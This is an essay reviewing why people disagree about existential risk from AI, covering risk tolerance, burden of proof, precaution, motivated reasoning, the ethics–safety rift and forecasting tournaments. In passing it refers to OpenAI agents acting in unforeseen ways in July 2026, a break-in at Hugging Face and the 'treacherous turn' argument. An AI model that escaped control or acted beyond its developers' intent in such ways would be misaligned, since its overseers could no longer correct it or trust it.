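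In earlier work, Jones found that people should accept relatively large risks of extinction from AI if AI also reduced mortality. This makes sense for people who care only about their own lives, since dying of cancer is as bad for them as dying in a catastrophe. It is much less convincing for anyone who cares whether humanity continues, because a delay in curing cancer would not end the species.

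### Small chances of ruin, and who may take them

A 1-in-8,000 chance of killing all eight billion people has the same expected loss as the certain death of one million, but many people would find the gamble worse. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for giving extra weight to the worst case. One is ambiguity aversion, which means acting as if the probabilities were unfavourable when nobody can state them precisely. The other is risk avoidance, which means giving worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would justify. An ambiguity-averse person who cannot choose between estimates of 0.12% and 20% for the probability of catastrophe would act on 20%. Better evidence about the probability could reassure that person, but it would not remove risk avoidance.

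The calculations so far, like Jones's model, assume that one decision-maker bears all the risks and receives all the benefits. In reality, a company's investors collect much of the profit from a powerful AI system, while everyone on Earth shares the risk. A surgeon may take a 1% risk with the life of a patient who has agreed to it, but not with the life of a passer-by. Some people think that AI companies are treating the rest of the world like the passer-by. The comparison has limits, because nearly every activity puts strangers at some risk, so requiring everyone's consent would stop nearly all activity. It would also let people who don't need new medicines block them for people who do.

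*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* examines cases in which several parties can each take such a decision alone. If they judge the benefits differently, the most optimistic one will act, so the group acts too often. For example, if ten companies each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one of them releases it is about 65%. The paper argues that such parties have reason to defer to the group.

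The paper also considers whether rational parties could avoid the problem by themselves. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's rationality and current estimates. But people in the AI dispute start from very different probabilities, so the theorem does not apply to them. Each party could also correct for its own optimism, as a sensible bidder at an auction does because the winner has often overestimated the prize, but AI companies have a commercial reason not to. Giving every party a veto would create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic party would then decide for everybody.

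### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines which side prevails when the evidence is inconclusive. Two people may both put the risk at about 2% and be unsure of that estimate, yet disagree about whether a company should have to show that its system is safe or a regulator should have to show that it isn't.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that both groups in the 2023 collaboration agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The groups disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI will wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, or that people will survive alongside something smarter than they are. One concerned participant called the two ways of thinking "default-success" and "default-failure". People who assume default-success list everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities,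 while people who assume default-failure list everything that would have to go right for it to survive.

The choice of which side bears the burden of proof can matter more than the evidence. Suppose there are four independent steps, each with a 30% chance of going badly. If extinction requires all four to go badly, its probability is 0.8%. If survival requires all four to go well, the probability of extinction is 76%. Which calculation applies depends on whether one working safeguard is enough to prevent disaster or every safeguard has to work. This is a causal question that researchers can investigate, so people don't have to choose between the calculations on the basis of their values.

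Values matter more in deciding which mistake to guard against. A false alarm means acting on a danger that isn't real, and a miss means overlooking one that is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists the choice between these errors as one way to understand precaution. Scientific journals mostly guard against false alarms, which makes sense when the worst result is a mistaken article. Heidy Khlaaf insists that scientific claims must be falsifiable, which is a reasonable rule for science. A government that applied it to policy would be choosing to miss an untestable danger rather than respond to a false one.

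*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a legal case for putting the burden of proof on AI developers. It draws on a 1995 dissent by Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice, in a case that New Zealand brought over French nuclear tests. He reasoned that whoever creates a threat of irreversible damage may hold most of the information about it. Similarly, the paper argues, developers should fully understand the dangers of their products before selling them. It also describes a weaker interpretation of precaution, under which uncertainty justifies regulation but doesn't require it. Even this interpretation could help governments defend their rules against claims under international economic law.

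However, developers may know more than anyone else and still not know enough. OpenAI did not foresee what its agents would do in July 2026. If Roman Yampolskiy is right that nobody can ever guarantee control of a superintelligence, a law requiring that guarantee would in effect ban building one. A duty to disclose what developers do know would be much easier to meet and would address most of Weeramantry's concern.

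### Precaution and experimentation

A well-known version of the precautionary principle, in the UN's 1992 Rio Declaration, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* traces the principle to the maxim "Live to fight another day". Applied to AI, the argument has four steps.

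1. Companies are racing to build systems they cannot reliably predict, and none can slow down alone.
2. Such a system could cause a catastrophe that nobody could reverse.
3. When damage may be irreversible, it is wrong to wait for proof.
4. Governments should therefore act before they have proof.

People who accept all four steps of the argument still disagree about what governments should do. The Cosmos Institute reports that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio want companies to spend a third of their research budgets on safety. The protest group PauseAI wants an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a ban on the largest training runs until researchers have solved alignment. The argument supports both proposals equally well, so choosing between them requires estimates of cost and effectiveness.

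Critics' strongest objection is to step 3. If the mere possibility of an irreversible disaster is enough to justify action, it also counts against the precautions, since a pause might lead to a disaster too. The rule would then forbid every option. Defenders can reply that only realistic possibilities should count. This is sensible, but it brings back the disagreement over probability. Someone has to decide how probable a disaster must be to count as realistic, and people who put the probability of extinction at 0.0001% will say that it doesn't qualify.

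Dean Ball and Tyler Cowen hold the alternative view, which one could call adaptive experimentation.

1. Nobody can predict AI's course with any confidence.
2. Rules written now would depend on such predictions, and governments find it hard to undo rules once they exist.
3. Society learns what a technology does by using it, and existing institutions such as the courts can correct specific harms as they appear.
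4. Governments should therefore let people use AI and respond to the harms that occur.

The main problem is in step 3, because people can learn from a failure only if someone survives and notices it. Lawsuits discourage carelessness only up to the amount a company can pay, and at $10 million a life, an accident that killed a million Americans would cost $10 trillion. Step 2 is true as far as it goes, but governments can repeal a bad law, while extinction is permanent. Defenders of experimentation can answer that AI will probably fail in small ways before it fails in large ones, and that banning its use would also keep people from discovering its faults. The break-in at Hugging Face partly supports them, because it exposed serious weaknesses and killed nobody. But OpenAI had missed the significance of earlier warning signs, which weakens the case for relying on small failures to teach developers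 what to fix.

Both arguments start from the claim that AI is unpredictable, so more evidence of unpredictability won't help to choose between them. They differ on whether people could recover from the first serious failure, one of the main points on which Yann LeCun and Yampolskiy also disagreed. That is a causal question, and even people who agreed on the answer might still disagree about whether needless regulation is worse than a small chance of an irreversible mistake.

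### How much of the dispute is about values

In Truong and colleagues' podcast study, conflicts over values made up only about 11% of the roots of disagreement over existential risk. That figure may be too low, because speakers seldom say how much risk they would tolerate or which side they think bears the burden of proof. Many of the conclusions in the study are about how large or controllable the risk is, and a guest can defend those without mentioning risk tolerance or the burden of proof.

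The study's results on the jobs debate weaken this objection. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both told Lex Fridman that AI would eliminate jobs. Truong and colleagues found that two of the four roots of Altman and Dalio's disagreement were about values. One was whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for urgent government action. The method can therefore detect a dispute over when to act, at least when the speakers discuss it.

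The sceptics' remarks in the 2023 collaboration are more direct evidence, because they address what level of risk counts as high. If people who put the risk well below 1% would regard 1% as high, their low estimates probably explain their lack of alarm better than an unusual tolerance for danger does. But the remarks come from individual members of a group of 11. The median sceptic also spent 80 hours on the project, and someone who thinks slowing AI down is morally wrong would have been less likely to volunteer for that.

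Values therefore probably explain little of why one person puts the risk at 0.12% and another at 20%. They could explain much more of the disagreement over costly measures such as a long pause. People also mix probability with values when they call a risk "negligible", which may mean that it is improbable or that it isn't worth the cost of preventing. Researchers could separate these meanings by asking people how probable a catastrophe would have to be to justify a particular measure, before asking for any estimate. If both sides named about 1% for a six-month pause, their disagreement over the pause would be mostly about probability. But if the concerned said 0.1% and the sceptics said 30%, they might still disagree about the pause after agreeing on the probability of catastrophe.

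## Group loyalty, interests and distrust

Hardly anyone can check every argument about alignment or the economics of automation, so people also form opinions about AI risk by relying on colleagues and writers they trust. This is usually sensible, and someone may reasonably change their mind because respected peers changed theirs. But peers tend to have read the same things. If fifty researchers in one laboratory worry about AI because they all found the same book persuasive, their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to fifty. People who work among sceptics see the opposite consensus, so members of both groups may believe that most informed people agree with them.

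In motivated reasoning, someone with a personal stake in a conclusion readily accepts evidence for it and searches hard for flaws in evidence against it, often without noticing. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, studies a form of this called cultural cognition, in which the stake is a person's place in a group. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) point out that it can serve the individual well. One voter's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but a voter whose opinion offends friends and colleagues can lose their trust, and sometimes a job. When everybody reasons this way, however, a society fails to agree on facts that matter to all its members. Few factual beliefs become signs of group loyalty like this. Democrats and Republicans, for example, agree that antibiotics work against bacterial infections.

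### Kahan's experiment and the attempts to repeat it

A popular explanation for public disputes over science is that people don't understand the evidence. If so, people who are good with numbers should disagree less. Kahan and colleagues tested this in 2013 by giving 1,111 American adults a numeracy test and then a small table of results from a fictional study. Some participants saw results for a skin cream for rashes, and others saw results for a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers swapped the column headings for half of each group, so the same numbers showed the cream or the ban doing good in one version and harm in the other.

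The researchers chose the numbers to mislead anyone who only glanced at them. Suppose 200 people who used a cream got better and 80 got worse, while 100 people who didn't use it got better and 20 got worse. Only 71% of the cream's users improved, compared with 83% of the others, but the cream looks effective at a glance because 200 is by far the largest number.

Overall, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer. On the skin cream question, more numerate people did better, whatever their politics. On the handgun question, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited the participant's side. Among highly numerate people, those whose politics the data supported were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than those whose politics the data contradicted. Among people with low numeracy, the gap was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues think that numerate people accepted the obvious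 reading when they liked it and worked out the ratios when they didn't.

The result became famous because it suggests that a better-informed public could be more divided, but it has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand repeated the experiment in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023), using five divisive topics, including gun control. Their 2,355 participants came from a nationally representative panel that one of the original researchers had agreed was suitable. Participants were again more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, by 9.3 percentage points. But numeracy improved their accuracy just as much when the answer went against their politics. In the gun-control version, only the less numerate participants showed a clear political bias. This is the reverse of Kahan's finding, although chance could explain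 the difference.

Stagnaro and colleagues count one success, six failures and three mixed results among earlier replication attempts by other teams. Some of these verdicts are debatable. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, say they reproduced the effect among 746 Western Europeans, but they found no extra polarization among the more numerate, and Stagnaro and colleagues list the published version as a failure. When Ballarini and Sloman (2017) reported an early failure in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, replied that the study lacked the statistical power to detect the effect and announced its own successful replication. Low power can't explain the failure of a later study that had twice as many participants as the original.

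The evidence for an effect of political identity is stronger. Some of that effect might be reasonable, since a person who has read ten studies pointing one way has good reason to double-check an eleventh that points the other. But when Stagnaro and colleagues accounted for participants' prior beliefs, the effect only fell from 9.3 to 8.1 points. Loyalty does seem to bias how people read data, and skill with numbers neither removes the bias nor clearly makes it worse. None of these experiments was about AI, and Kahan asked about guns, which Americans had already been fighting over for decades.

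### AI ethics and AI safety

The longest-running group conflict in the AI dispute is between two sets of researchers who both want to restrain AI companies. AI ethics deals mainly with harms from existing systems, such as biased decisions, deepfakes and loss of privacy, while AI safety deals mainly with the danger that future systems will escape human control. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the two terms meant more or less the same thing until he took a year's leave in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI and learned that the communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, thinks the remark is exaggerated but closer to the truth than one would wish.

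The dispute became much more visible in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it. Researchers in AI ethics objected that the letter focused on speculative dangers and overlooked the harm AI companies were already causing. That June, a *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) reports a related complaint from the AI researcher Mark Riedl, who said that research funding and attention are limited.

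By then the AI ethics and AI safety communities had other grievances against each other. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collected them from articles, blogs and social media. People in AI ethics see the safety community as a wealthy, mostly white and male circle that wins money and influence while belittling their expertise. Some suffered professionally for exposing biased algorithms, often at companies that now say they care about safety. Safety researchers complain that critics call them a religion instead of answering their arguments, and that people who dismiss language models as "spicy autocorrect" haven't thought about what agents built on them could do. They also resent the claim, made by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres among others, that their movement grew out of an ideology rooted in eugenics. Even a perfect forecast of the risk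 would not resolve most of these grievances. Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references to protect individuals, so readers can't judge how common each complaint is.

### Whether extinction talk crowds out present harms

Those who make the charge of distraction assume that AI ethics and AI safety compete for a fixed supply of attention and money. Häggström points out that publicity for one field may also enlarge the total. Suppose that ethics receives 80 of 100 units of funding and safety receives 20. If safety's share doubles and the total stays the same, ethics drops to 60. If the publicity also raises the total to 150, ethics rises to 90. In this example, ethics gains as long as the total grows by more than a third.

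Häggström cites two early studies. Erich Grunewald found that several measures of attention and funding for AI ethics rose substantially after the open letters of spring 2023. Daniel Friedrich found in an experiment that people who had first read about AI safety concerns were more willing to support action on ethics problems. Grunewald's evidence is weaker, because GPT-4 came out that same spring and would have drawn attention to every question about AI even without the letters.

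The largest test is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 American and British participants in total, they showed people five news items about AI catastrophe, AI's immediate harms or AI's benefits, while a control group saw none. The catastrophe stories raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or job losses, which participants thought more likely than catastrophe whichever stories they had read. In the second experiment, the catastrophe stories lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of 10, which hints at some distraction. However, that result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests,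 and the third and largest experiment did not replicate it.

This is good evidence that the public can worry about two things at once. It is weaker evidence on Riedl's complaint, because a participant can rate both dangers highly, while a foundation can't spend the same money on two projects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Someone could test whether the two fields compete by tracking the main funders' budgets and the time legislators spend on each subject, preferably over a period when total interest in AI was flat. In 2023 interest was growing so fast that both fields could gain even if they were competing.

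### Replies to the charge

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Torben Swoboda and colleagues test the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They consider four supposed effects of such talk. It is said to feed hype and investment, let executives dominate policy discussions while arguing for self-regulation, help companies steer debate towards the future, and lead politicians to write laws about the future too. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms. They find little support for any of the four claims. For example, the success of ChatGPT explains the investment boom more simply, and in 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. They accept that there are some trade-offs, since a company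 that spends its effort cleaning biased training data may be doing nothing about loss of control.

The paper's counterexamples are fair, but a few American cases can't show what happened in Brussels or inside a grant committee. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

Häggström expected AI ethics and AI safety to tell each other to be quiet, but found that such calls come overwhelmingly from AI ethics. This may be because AI safety already has the attention of governments and has no need to ask its rivals to step aside. He thinks that whether work on extinction risk is a distraction depends on whether the risk is real. If it is a fantasy, money spent on it is wasted, but if it is real, silencing the people who work on it is reckless. He says his own sympathies are mostly with AI safety. He also advises his side to stop appealing to the interests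 of people who might live millions of years from now, because this makes an urgent danger sound remote and puts off people who care about injustice today.

Sætra and Danaher find the quarrel odd from the standpoint of corporate risk management. A chemical company has to prevent spills this year and prepare for its business model to fail one day, and no competent board would treat one as a distraction from the other. They suggest that both groups plot each danger by likelihood and impact, and decide whether to tolerate it, treat it, transfer it or stop the activity that causes it. This plan is weak because the groups disagree most about where to plot extinction. Sætra and Danaher tentatively rate it as low likelihood, which many safety researchers would reject. They recognize another obstacle, which is that some critics see discussing extinction as a political move that strengthens the wrong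 people. They think it would help to keep that objection separate from the question of how large the risk is.

### More than two camps

The picture of safety and ethics researchers as two hostile camps is inaccurate. In Field's survey, many experts wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe but also thought people exaggerate it. Bristow and colleagues list other questions that divide opinion within each camp, such as whether companies should release the inner workings of their models and whether anyone can still change the technology's course. Security specialists, open-source developers, people in poorer countries and enthusiasts for faster progress fit neither camp. Both camps distrust technology companies and support many of the same regulations. They do differ in their values, since safety researchers tend to weigh the interests of the greatest number of people, including future people,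 while ethics researchers give priority to those who are worst off now. But Bristow and colleagues trace the split partly to different forecasts. Safety researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build agents they can't control, while ethics researchers consider this negligibly likely in the foreseeable future.

The stereotype matters because people may start to conform to it. When people adopt their opinions as a fixed set, fewer of them agree with each side about something and can explain one side to the other. In the short version of their paper for the AIES conference on AI, ethics and society, Bristow and colleagues propose five ways to prevent this.

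1. Build institutions that cover every kind of harm, with separate departments responsible for different ones.
2. Run joint projects that include people from many disciplines and from both communities. The full paper mentions open letters on deepfakes and on legal protection for independent testers of AI.
3. Test disputed claims wherever possible, including the claim that the two fields compete for resources.
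4. Be a "surprising validator", someone who says so publicly when the other side is right.
5. Where appropriate, give the public a say in how companies design and govern AI, for instance through citizens' assemblies.

They illustrate these strategies but offer no evidence that any of them reduces hostility. The first works only if there is enough money for all the departments, and the two sides disagree about whether there is. Hoes and Gilardi have made progress on the third by testing part of the distraction charge. The fourth requires no money, but if Kahan is right about loyalty, a person who tries it can lose the trust of their own group. Gary Marcus took that risk when he called the Hugging Face break-in a wake-up call.

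### Accusations of interest

Both the concerned and the sceptics say that money explains what AI companies tell the public, but they are referring to opposite statements. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that companies talk about extinction to escape regulation. Tobacco executives answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, but AI executives, he says, point to a terrifying future, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the makers of AI can control AI. He notes that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium in March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and that none of them stopped work. Six months later Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning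 and praised American companies' voluntary rules.

According to Bristow and colleagues, talk of extinction also benefits companies because it makes their products sound powerful, attracts staff and investors, and can lead to expensive rules that small competitors can't afford.

The opposite accusation is that companies play down the danger to keep regulators away. Swoboda and colleagues note that the tobacco and energy industries usually downplayed risks, and they cite a 2024 complaint in which whistleblowers said OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes new US political funds meant to help elect legislators who oppose AI regulation. Some prominent sceptics also have money at stake. Marc Andreessen invests in technology companies, and Nick Clegg was an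 executive at Meta when he played down speculative predictions about AI.

Both accusations could be true, even of the same company. A firm might warn about AI in general, which does it little harm, and then lobby against any particular law that would bind it. Comparing a company's public statements with its position on each bill would help check this. Kayser-Bril's evidence doesn't establish that it happens. He offers no proof of coordination and thinks a secret agreement unlikely, and the order of events he describes would be much the same if ChatGPT had simply frightened people.

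Even a proven motive would not show that a claim is false, because a company can profit from saying something true. Suppose a company would warn of extinction with a probability of 80% whether or not the danger was real. Its warning would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so listeners should neither raise nor lower their estimate of the risk. They can also examine the reasoning behind the claim, such as the argument for the treacherous turn, without trusting the person who presents it. A critic who treats every warning as marketing and every reassurance as evasion can explain anything a company says, but those explanations do not help to establish whether AI is dangerous.

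Häggström makes the same kind of argument from the other side. He finds that AI ethicists seldom give good reasons for dismissing the risk of extinction, and he looks for psychological causes. He suggests that some may have joked about the Terminator films so often that they came to believe the subject was silly. He also suggests that others see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalized groups, and that a disaster that kills everyone doesn't fit well into that view. He calls these explanations speculative, and they are no better evidence about AI than the accusations against the companies.

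Motives matter more when outsiders can't check a claim for themselves. Only OpenAI knows everything its agents did during a test, so its interests are a good reason to demand independent access to the records. Statements that go against the speaker's interests also deserve more weight than those that serve them. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic to warn about AI, so it is hard to argue that he was protecting his salary, although a post as widely read as his brings other rewards. Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace is harder to interpret, because a general slowdown would hold back both his company, Anthropic, and its rivals.

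### Whether the issue is becoming partisan

In 2024 Bristow and colleagues wrote that some people on both the left and the right took uncontrollable AI seriously and others did not, and that the issue was not yet fully partisan. American politicians have since moved further apart. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, both on the left, proposed the 2026 bill for a pause, while President Trump rejected any measures to slow AI. If cultural cognition works as Kahan describes, splits like this turn a factual question into a sign of group loyalty, because well-known figures on each side show their followers what people like them believe.

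Voters have shown little sign so far of following. In all five national polls that Hendrix counted, most adults wanted AI to slow down or thought it was moving too fast. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% of voters backed the Sanders and Casar bill. Voters lean towards the two parties in roughly equal numbers, so even if every Democratic-leaning voter supported the bill, more than a third of Republican-leaning voters must have supported it too. That is high Republican support for a bill by Bernie Sanders, though some may have agreed with the pollster's description without knowing whose bill it was. The national total could also hide a wide gap between the parties, since 68% support could come from 68% of each side or from 95% of one and 41% of the other.

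The politicians and companies don't split into two clear camps either. Executives and employees of leading AI companies have asked for AI development to slow down, so on this issue they are closer to Sanders than to a president who favours their industry. Dean Ball, who drafted the administration's AI plan, was deeply troubled by the break-in at Hugging Face. As long as people like these keep speaking up, Republicans can worry about AI without seeming to change sides.

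Extinction may also be too remote from most people's lives to become a party issue soon. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for groups that want stronger AI policy, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people. They recommend campaigning on these themes to build support for measures against AI risks, including catastrophic ones. This would bring safety campaigners closer to the concerns of AI ethics, but it could deepen distrust if people felt their worry about their children was being used to win support for a different cause.

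Repeating the same poll question and reporting the answers by party would show whether the gap is growing. Pollsters should ask about the danger separately from the remedy, since a Republican who opposes a pause because Sanders proposed it may be just as worried about AI as a Democrat who supports one.

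## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Commentators who are wrong about AI seldom face consequences, so loyalty and self-interest can easily influence what they say. Forecasting tournaments are meant to change that. Organizers write precise questions, participants answer with probabilities, and the organizers reward accuracy once the outcomes are known. This gives participants at least one reason to be accurate regardless of which side the answer helps.

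### Questions, probabilities and scores

A forecasting question names an event and a deadline so that the answer can be checked, as in "Will an AI system win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025?" A vaguer claim, such as "AI will soon transform mathematics", is compatible with almost any outcome. Forecasters say that a question "resolves" when its answer becomes known. Stating probabilities as numbers removes another ambiguity, since two people who both call a disaster "unlikely" may have 20% and 0.1% in mind.

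The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Here are the scores for two forecasts of rain:

| Forecast | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |
| 60% | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

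A bolder forecaster scores better when right and worse when wrong, but exaggerating worsens the expected score. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p. Someone who believes 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by reporting 70%, and 0.30 by reporting 100%. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

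The forecasting site Metaculus uses another scoring rule, the log score, which its *Scores FAQ* explains. It is based on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. The choice of rule matters for rare disasters. If an event occurs after one person gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998. The natural logarithms of their probabilities are −4.6 and −6.9, so the log score penalizes the second person much more heavily.

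### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest tournament on existential risk from June to October 2022, ending just before the release of ChatGPT. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record on short-term questions, and 80 experts on AI and other threats. The institute's early summary of the AI results swaps these two counts. This must be an error, because the summary's own table lists answers from 88 superforecasters, and a later post by the institute gives 89.

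The tournament had four stages and 59 questions. Participants began by forecasting alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), superforecasters and experts then joined separate online groups, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on the project. The organizers also had superforecasters and experts debate each other and let them revise their forecasts. They offered rewards for accuracy and for written explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

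In these forecasts, catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant the human population falling below 5,000, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains. Neither definition covers a future in which billions of people survive but have no say in what happens, so the forecasts can't be compared directly with answers to the AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment.

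| Outcome by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The experts in the first two rows specialized in AI. They put the chance of extinction from AI about eight times higher than the superforecasters did. The institute's 2023 announcement, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, reports that the two groups differed most over AI and least over nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for one risk also tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests that part of the disagreement was about how fragile the world is in general.

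The groups agreed more about money. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Asked to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on these risks, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second in the closing survey. They may have thought that AI deserved less money than nuclear weapons overall but was underfunded in 2022.

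### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

Philip Tetlock, a University of Pennsylvania psychologist who pioneered the study of superforecasters, accepts in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find. For example, a tournament held in 2022 cannot pay its participants then for being right about 2100.

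The tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. For example, members of two groups might each have to guess the other group's median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI. They can't talk to one another, so they need an answer they can expect everyone else to choose too. The best-supported estimate is a natural choice, much as two people who lose each other in a strange city might both head for the main station.

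Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method in *Reciprocal Scoring*, using questions whose outcomes became known. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to a proper scoring rule based on real outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the method works for events a lifetime away. If all the forecasters share a mistaken view, that view is also the best guess at what the others will say, so reciprocal scoring would reward it.

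In the tournament, the people who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every cause. This does not necessarily mean that the lower estimates are better, because someone whose estimate is far above everyone else's, and who assumes that others roughly agree, will predict others' answers badly even if their own estimate is correct.

### Why few people changed their minds

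Four months of discussion, with money offered for good arguments, barely changed either side's views. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when it will be a long time before anyone can know whether they were right. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried others were.

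That pattern fits motivated reasoning, but it would also appear if the worried participants were right, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it surpasses people has no reason to make unusual forecasts for 2024. The explanation also has to apply to the superforecasters, who were just as free of embarrassing feedback when they kept their low estimates.

Participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format. They exchanged written comments with about a dozen mostly anonymous team-mates, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another had wanted to set up calls to examine the assumptions behind the disagreements. Having 59 questions to cover also made it hard to spend long on any one of them.

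Differences in who joined the tournament and who stayed may explain some of the original gap. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may therefore have been unusually interested in existential risk, even among people who study it.

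Estimates of small probabilities also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when the question used odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought experts and superforecasters would be less affected, since most experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is likely, but even a hundredth of the effect on the public would be far larger than the gap between experts and superforecasters.

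### The questions that have resolved

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were in. (The larger total presumably counts each date and part of the original 59 separately.) The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
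|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But the same advances in language models led to all four, so the real ratio is probably closer to that for a single result, between two and four to one.

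An earlier experiment had a similar outcome. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, while the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

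Both groups made the opposite mistake in climate technology, where they overestimated progress, and here the experts did worse. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

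Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, with no statistically significant difference between them. Both did far better than educated members of the public. However, the typical participant did not beat two simple rules, forecasting no change and extending the current trend. These rules were hard to beat because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but even the median did not clearly beat extending the trend.

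### Whether slow forecasts discredit low estimates of risk

The case against the superforecasters is that their low estimates of risk depended partly on their expectation of slow progress. When asked to assume that AI matching human abilities would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100. AI has since advanced much faster than they expected, which is a reason to trust their estimates of its risk less.

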